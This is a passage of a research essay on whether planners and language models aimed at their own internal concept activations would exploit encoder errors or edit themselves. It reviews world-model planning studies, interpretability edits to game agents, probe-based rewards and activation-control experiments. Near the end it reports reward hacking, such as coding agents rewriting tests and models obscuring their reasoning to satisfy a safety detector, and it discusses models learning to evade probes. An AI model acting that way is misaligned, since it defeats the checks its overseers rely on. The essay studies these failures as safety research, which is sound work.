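Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, while the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. We would expect such failures from Turner's general argument about evaluators, but the results only partly support his pessimism, since nearly half of the combinations were mostly sound. However, the test was fairly mild, because the best possible score was a distance of 0, which meant matching the encoding of a real photograph. A planner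 told to make a concept fire as strongly as possible would have no such stopping point.

In one scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a simulated pusher had to move a block into position. The task succeeded with four rounds of search at one planning step but failed with twelve, even though the plan scored better. The block ended up in much the same position both times, but success also required the pusher to be in the right place.

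The type of search matters too. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied a planner that starts with one action sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction most reduces the predicted distance. They define the model-simulator gap as

Δ = L_env − L_model

where L_model is the predicted distance to the goal and L_env is the distance after the simulator has carried out the plan and the encoder has processed the result. In a simulated maze, this planner steadily reduced the predicted distance while the real one failed to improve. CEM had almost no gap there. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems in a maze task with DINO-WM, so the two studies agree on this point. But it lost half of them on Wall with the same family of models, so its good record in the maze was no guarantee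 for other tasks.

Replanning from new observations corrects some of these errors. On Wall, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan when each search stopped after 10 rounds. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), replanning raised success from 36% to 52% for a planner that looked 30 steps ahead.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong encodings

A bad plan can score well because the predictor forecasts the wrong encoding or because the encoder places a bad outcome close to the goal. The first error occurred on Wall, where the predictor was wrong about where the agent would end up. The diamond planner makes the second error. It correctly predicts a vault full of glass stones, but its concept misclassifies them as diamonds.

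In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) found both by replaying a simulated robot arm's failed attempts to move a cube. The planner used a small world model, LeWorldModel. In each case, they reset the simulator to the moment of decision and tried another plan the search had considered.

In the first case, the forecast was wrong. The planner chose a plan with a predicted distance of 2.87 from the goal, but the encoding of its real outcome was 227.16 away. The alternative had a predicted distance of 55.00 and a real one of 81.32, a much smaller error. The encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, and the alternative succeeded when it was run.

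In the second case, the encoder itself was wrong. The chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its target, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away, close enough to succeed. But the encoding of the worse outcome was closer to the goal (207.37, against 345.24 for the better one), so a planner with a perfect predictor would still have preferred the worse outcome. This is a small, real version of the glass-stone plan. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the failures, so the cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

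Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, carried out 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting points per task and measured how well two scores ranked the sequences by their physical distance from the goal. One score used the predicted encoding, and the other used the encoding of the real outcome. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a ranking unrelated to distance.

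| Task with LeWorldModel | Predicted encoding | Encoding of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a jointed arm to a target | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Pushing a block into place | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Nearly all of the trouble with the jointed arm came from the predictor. For the cube, even perfect forecasts would not have helped the planner choose between these sequences, and the same was true of the other four kinds of world model tested. The sequences all came from LeWorldModel's search, so this was a harder test than ranking random actions, but a relevant one because these are the choices a planner has to make.

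Other results also point to the encoder, or to how the planner uses it. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), giving a newer Meta model a better predictor raised success on simulated robot-arm tasks from 35.2% to 58.3%, while a system that represents the scene as separate objects reached 86.1%. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a version of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The least accurate of three versions did best on the distant goals. The paper argues that the model already encodes what it needs, but the planner's distance measure can't use it. A retargeted planner could fail in the same way if its search read only the diamond concept's response.

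### Remedies

One remedy is to train the world model on the planner's own bad plans. Agrawal and colleagues ran their planner's action sequences in the simulator, recorded what happened and added the results to the training data. They compared this with adversarial training, in which they made small changes to recorded actions and encodings, choosing those that most increased the predictor's error. They then trained the predictor to forecast the original outcome despite the changes. All success rates below include replanning.

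| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's own plans | Adversarial training | Original model with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans made no difference on two of the three tasks, and it didn't reduce the model-simulator gap in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that small changes to an action made the planner's score jump around, creating many false low points where the planner could get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed these out, but more examples of bad plans did not. So an engineer who found the errors a planner was exploiting and added them to the training set might see it move on to others.

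Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, using a single 30-round search with CEM and no replanning:

| Remedy | Final plan succeeds | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 37% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% | Not reported |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | Not reported |
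| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Retrain with positions corrected by the simulator | 82% | 5% |

Penalising disagreement between predictors is a standard way to make a planner avoid plans its model is uncertain about, but it helps only where the predictors differ. If all five learned from the same incorrect positions, they probably shared much of the error and made similar bad forecasts.

The round-trip check, which Tian and colleagues designed, works backwards from the forecast. A small extra network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would lead from one to the other. The planner then compares this with the movement the plan actually orders. If r is the mismatch and λ is its weight, the plan's new score is its predicted distance plus λr. The planner will prefer a good plan to a bad one if

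λ(r_bad − r_good) > distance_good − distance_bad

In the first case from Zeng and colleagues, the bad plan's penalty would have to exceed the good plan's by more than 55.00 − 2.87 = 52.13 for the planner to prefer the good plan. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time, but it lowered success from 67% to 52% for one planner that rarely lost solved problems.

Tian and colleagues also tried to identify individual bad plans without running them. On Wall, the predicted distance separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance, and no other measure they tried did much better. The model's predicted final states for failing plans nearly always looked like ordinary scenes. This is a problem for any planner meant to catch its own mistakes by checking its predicted outcomes, because the search has already selected those outcomes for looking right.

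The round-trip check avoids this problem by using the actions as well as the forecast. It catches wrong forecasts but would not catch the glass stones, because a plan to run a glass furnace agrees perfectly with a forecast of a vault full of glass. The mistake comes afterwards, when the concept responds to the glass. Fixing that kind of error requires changing the encoder. Zeng and colleagues did this partly by training it to report the true positions of the robot and the cube, taken from the simulator. The share of comparisons in which the encoder failed to reflect a physical difference properly fell from 45.5% to 32.8%, and success rose from about 70% to 82%. But this training requires correct answers, which engineers can supply for cubes and diamonds but probably not for human welfare.

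One remedy, *Skill-JEPA* (2026), keeps a planner's first candidates close to actions the model saw in training and proves a limit on the model's prediction error for them. The proof covers a single step of prediction and no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the planner a second target, a numerical description of the desired final state, so a plan that matches only the goal's encoding no longer gets the best score. *D-JEPA* (2026) adapts the world model to choosing between actions, which raised success on two tasks with a physical robot arm from 64% to 81% with V-JEPA 2-AC's planner unchanged.

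### A planner with no self-edit to choose

These planners can't tamper with their own encoders, because their actions only move an arm or a simulated agent. They also have no model of themselves. For example, a predictor trained on videos of robot arms has learned how cups and grippers move, but has no variable for the computer that runs it. The planners' behaviour therefore can't show whether a planner would choose to edit itself if it had the chance.

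The formula doesn't show which rule the planner follows either. The predictor forecasts the encoder's output for a future image, and as long as the encoder stays frozen, its output for that image is the same now as it will be later. The planner's score therefore fits both the later-activation rule, under which the diamond planner edits its concept, and the rule of a goal-seeking planner, which applies its present concept to its future inputs.

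Engineers could separate the two by adding a button that makes the encoder output the goal's encoding whatever the camera sees, and including some presses in the training data. If they built that data by recording the encoder's output while the robot was running, the predictor would learn that pressing the button brings the distance to 0, and the planner would press it. If they instead saved the camera images and encoded them later with a frozen copy of the original encoder, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's training, the predictor would learn that the button changes nothing in the scene, and the planner would not press it to reach the goal.

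Encoding the images afterwards would not keep a printed photograph of the finished task from misleading the planner. The frozen copy would encode the photograph too, and might well place it close to the goal. If the training data showed the arm holding such a photograph up to the camera, the planner could learn to do that instead of the task.

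## Experiments that change or reward internal representations

The robot planners took their target from a photograph and could not alter their own encoders. Other researchers have edited a trained agent's representations of goals and plans, rewarded networks based on their internal activations, and asked language models to shift their own activations.

### A maze network sent to the wrong place

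*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 grids of activations, each laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers found 11 grids whose high values followed the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze but replaced these 11 grids with the ones it had produced for a second maze. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

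Next, they picked a location and set a single activation there, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often walked towards that location and ignored the real cheese, but their control was only partial. The geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen location averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per move, the network would complete a ten-move path without a wrong step only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

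The altered network went to a place in the maze. If its goal had been only a high activation, it would have had no reason to move, because the researchers were already holding the activation high. This is weak evidence about a retargeted planner, though, since the network may not compare plans, and nothing suggests that it represents its own activations. The edit also seems to have changed the network's estimate of where the cheese was rather than its goal. A false map would have a similar effect on the diamond planner, sending it to dig in an empty field.

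### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that seems to compare plans. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one wrong push. Nobody built a world model or a search algorithm into the network, but for each square, its activations represent the direction from which the agent will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it.

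Together, these representations form a plan for the whole board. The agent extends the plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandons routes that turn out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, its plans improved.

The researchers read the plans with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a network's activations. A probe also supplies a vector for each possible answer, such as "down" or "never", and adding that vector to the activations should make the network represent that answer. They tested this on 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one, by adding the "never" vector at the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the first square of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used vectors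 from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, with untrained probes | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between untrained probes, but the trained probes did much better on average at every layer.

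So the edits changed what happened on the board as well as the activations. They changed the agent's route but not its goal, and it still put every box on a target. Shah doubted that trained systems would contain a search that engineers could retarget. This agent appears to have learned a search, which is some evidence against his view, but the experiment doesn't show that engineers could give that search a different goal.

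### Two attempts to retarget a Craftax agent

Thomas Bush, the first author of the Sokoban study, tried to change an agent's goal in *Searching for Goals*, a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where it must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent has about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps. Bush chose Craftax because it has many goals and subgoals, which he thought might encourage the agent to learn long-term reasoning that he could aim at something else.

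Bush first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. He trained linear probes to predict various goals, and they were highly accurate. But probes given only the game's raw observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. When he added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations, the agent did not pursue other goals.

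The comparison with raw observations shows that the accuracy of the first probes was not enough to conclude that they had found the goal. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. This seems plausible, but the agent could instead represent its goals in a form that a linear probe can't read.

His second approach was to change the agent's weights:

1. He trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
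2. He found the weights that had changed most.
3. He transplanted only those weights into the original agent and measured how much of the new reward it earned.

Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one. Bush used this method to produce agents that killed cows, made torches or built bridges across water. He measured success by what the agents did in the game, so the transplants changed their behaviour and not just their activations.

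This falls short of retargeting because Bush needed a working reward for each new goal before he could find the weights, and retargeting is meant to work without one. He also found no common set of weights that he could aim at any goal. He thinks the transplanted weights probably strengthen immediate reactions, so that the agent attacks a cow when it sees one but doesn't plan how to find more cows. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a version of the post on the forum LessWrong, describes the research as preliminary.

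If Bush is right, the agent has no planner to retarget. It wouldn't compare a future with many dead cows to one in which its cow concept is highly active, so its behaviour can't show which it would prefer. He suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to retarget, since the models' training text covers almost anything an engineer might want the agents to pursue.

### Rewarding a translated internal state

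Engineers can also train an agent to reach internal states they have chosen, without changing its goal representation. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Somniloquy. It builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and then trains an agent on futures the model predicts. Somniloquy adds a translator that turns a sequence of the model's internal states into a sentence. The translator learns from correct descriptions supplied by a program with access to the simulator's true state.

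To train an agent to go to a red key, the researchers reward it when the translation of an imagined future first includes that request. If s₀…s_t are the internal states up to time t, the reward is

R(s_t) = 1 if the translation of s₀…s_t includes the goal and the translation of s₀…s_{t−1} does not, and 0 otherwise.

The agent never gets reward from the environment. In their test, Barker and Leonetti trained the world model on 50,000 random steps in a small grid world, then froze it. They then trained four agents inside the model, one for each of four objects. After 100 updates, each agent reached its object every time in the real grid world. Agents trained on the true reward did equally well.

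An agent can therefore learn to reach an object in the world from a reward that depends entirely on internal states. The conditions made this fairly easy, because the agents could not change the translator, which had learned from correct descriptions of one unchanging room and may have made few misreadings they could exploit. The test was also too simple to reveal much difference between rewards. Even a cruder reward, given for the last imagined state instead of the one in which the agent reached the object, led to perfect success in the real grid world.

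Barker and Leonetti could make the test harder by adding an object that the translator mistakes for a red key, the grid world's equivalent of the glass stones. They acknowledge that when a translation doesn't match what happens, they can't tell whether the error comes from the world model or the translator.

### Rewarding a language model with its own features

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a similar idea to make the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods. They trained probes on its activations, using labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that could search the web. Training then worked as follows:

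1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If a claim looks false, the model has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and it writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes the response, and a further probe reads the copy's activations to estimate whether the response fixes the mistake.
4. The estimate becomes the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

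When run with the probes, the resulting model was 58% less likely than the original to state falsehoods. It did about as well as the original on standard tests. Goodfire, the company behind the work, put the cost of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500. With Gemini as the judge, the same money would have paid for only three to five steps.

This is evidence that an internal representation can be a useful target for training, even for something as abstract as factual accuracy. But the model learned to write responses that score well on probes of the frozen copy's activations, and these need not be accurate. Each of the two reward probes ranks a good response above a bad one about 88% of the time, so a convincing but false correction could earn a high reward, just as glass stones score highly with the diamond concept. At least in these experiments, though, performance improved under stronger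 selection, when the trained model wrote several responses and the system kept the one with the highest reward.

### Frozen and changing readers

Prasad and colleagues could have read the activations of the model they were training. Goodfire's reason for using a frozen copy was to stop the model from learning to evade the probes. Let x be the text that the model writes, θ₀ its original weights and θ its current weights. The reward is then one of the following:

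- With a frozen reader, r(x; θ₀)
- With a changing reader, r(x; θ)

If the reader is frozen, the model can increase its reward only by writing different text. If the reader changes, the reward for the same text can also rise because the model has come to represent it differently. Freezing the reader is like scoring the diamond planner's outcomes with its present concept, C₀, while letting the reader change is more like scoring them with C₁, the concept the planner will have later.

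Suppose the original model's activations give an honest correction a reward of 0.6 and a bluff 0.4. After some training, the model's representations have shifted, and its activations now give the bluff 0.8. Rewards read from the model being trained would start to reinforce bluffing, while rewards read from a frozen copy of the original would still favor the honest correction. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't directly push the model to inflate its own reward, because it makes highly rewarded text more likely without calculating how a change in the weights would alter the activations used to compute the reward. But the shift could still happen by accident, since the same weights produce both the text and those activations, and nothing keeps the reward accurate as the weights change.

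The post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes a design closer to the second kind. During training, it calculates a reward for every token (a piece of text) from the activations of internal features. The post contrasts this with earlier work that trained a reward model on such features and then froze it.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability* sets out a common objection to all such methods. If engineers detect bad thoughts in a model's activations and penalise them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. Training against a method of reading models would then eventually ruin it. Using a frozen copy protects the reward from this, because the probes read the copy's activations rather than those of the model being trained. It doesn't guarantee that the same probes would still work on the trained model, or that the frozen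 reader is right about glass.

### Language models that change their own activations

In those experiments, training changed the weights. Researchers have also tested whether a language model can change its activations when asked, with its weights fixed. If it can't, a planner built from one could hardly pursue its own activation by thinking differently, whatever its goal.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a technique from neuroscience called neurofeedback. In the human version, a person sees a score calculated from their brain activity and tries to change it. Someone trying to lower a fear score while looking at pictures of spiders, for example, might imagine friendlier ones. In the version for language models, the prompt contains up to 256 sentences, each with a label showing whether the model's activations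 for that sentence were high or low along some direction. The prompt doesn't say what the direction represents. The model then has one of three tasks:

- In the reporting task, it predicts the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it writes a sentence that should produce activations matching a given label.
- In the implicit control task, it gets a sentence chosen at random and has to shift its activations towards the label while processing it.

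The models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, could do all three to some extent. They did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. They also had more control over directions that accounted for much of the variation in their activations than over those that accounted for little.

Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control and almost absent in the early layers. Larger models generally had more control, and the largest Llama model could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range by choosing what to write. But the control was imprecise. For some directions, examples meant for a different direction had a larger effect than examples meant for that one.

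In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested a simpler kind of control. He asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's representation became stronger in some layers. It was weaker when he told the models not to think about aquariums, though still slightly above its usual level. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text.

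Lindsey got very similar results when he replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded if it thought about the word. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model raising an activation for the sake of something else. But the prompt drew attention to the word and suggested what to do, so the result shows only that a promise of reward can influence a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model would look for ways to raise them on its own.

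Lindsey thinks Ji-An and colleagues' results may have a less interesting explanation. Their prompt tells the model to imitate sentences with a certain label, so its activations may shift only because it is preparing to write something similar, even when the researchers supply the sentence. He says his own experiment has a similar weakness, although he told the models they didn't need to write about the word. The ability may not require introspection either, since a model could use the same mechanisms that let it write about aquariums, without representing what its activations are doing.

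Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether models have such a representation. He switched on a concept inside the model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and none of the standard models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Models could also copy out a line of text correctly while reporting a different word that he had injected at the same point. This suggests that a language model can sometimes distinguish the text it is given from the concepts active inside it. A planner would need to make that distinction before it could knowingly choose a high activation of its diamond concept over diamonds. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable, and that he has not directly identified internal representations of the models' own thoughts.

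Later work has found similar limits. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that models' access to their internal states depends heavily on context, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. In one study it cites, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning.

The most worrying result for the retargeting proposal may be that models are best at controlling meaningful directions, since those are the ones engineers would look for. Suppose engineers aim a language model's planning at the later activation of its diamond concept. The model could get a high score without editing its weights. It could write about diamonds, which should raise the activation as explicit control does, or try to keep the concept active while writing about something else. If the engineers instead used the world model's estimate of how many diamonds will be in the vault,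 neither method should help unless that estimate also rises whenever diamonds are the topic.

### Reward hacking by language-model agents

Agents also sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests its program is supposed to pass. Ji-An and colleagues mention a related case from 2025, in which OpenAI's reasoning models obscured their written reasoning after being trained to satisfy a safety detector. In both cases, the signal comes from outside the model. Such behaviour shows at most that an agent pursues a score, and perhaps only that training rewarded habits that happened to raise it. It isn't evidence that the agent wants a high activation of one of its own concepts.
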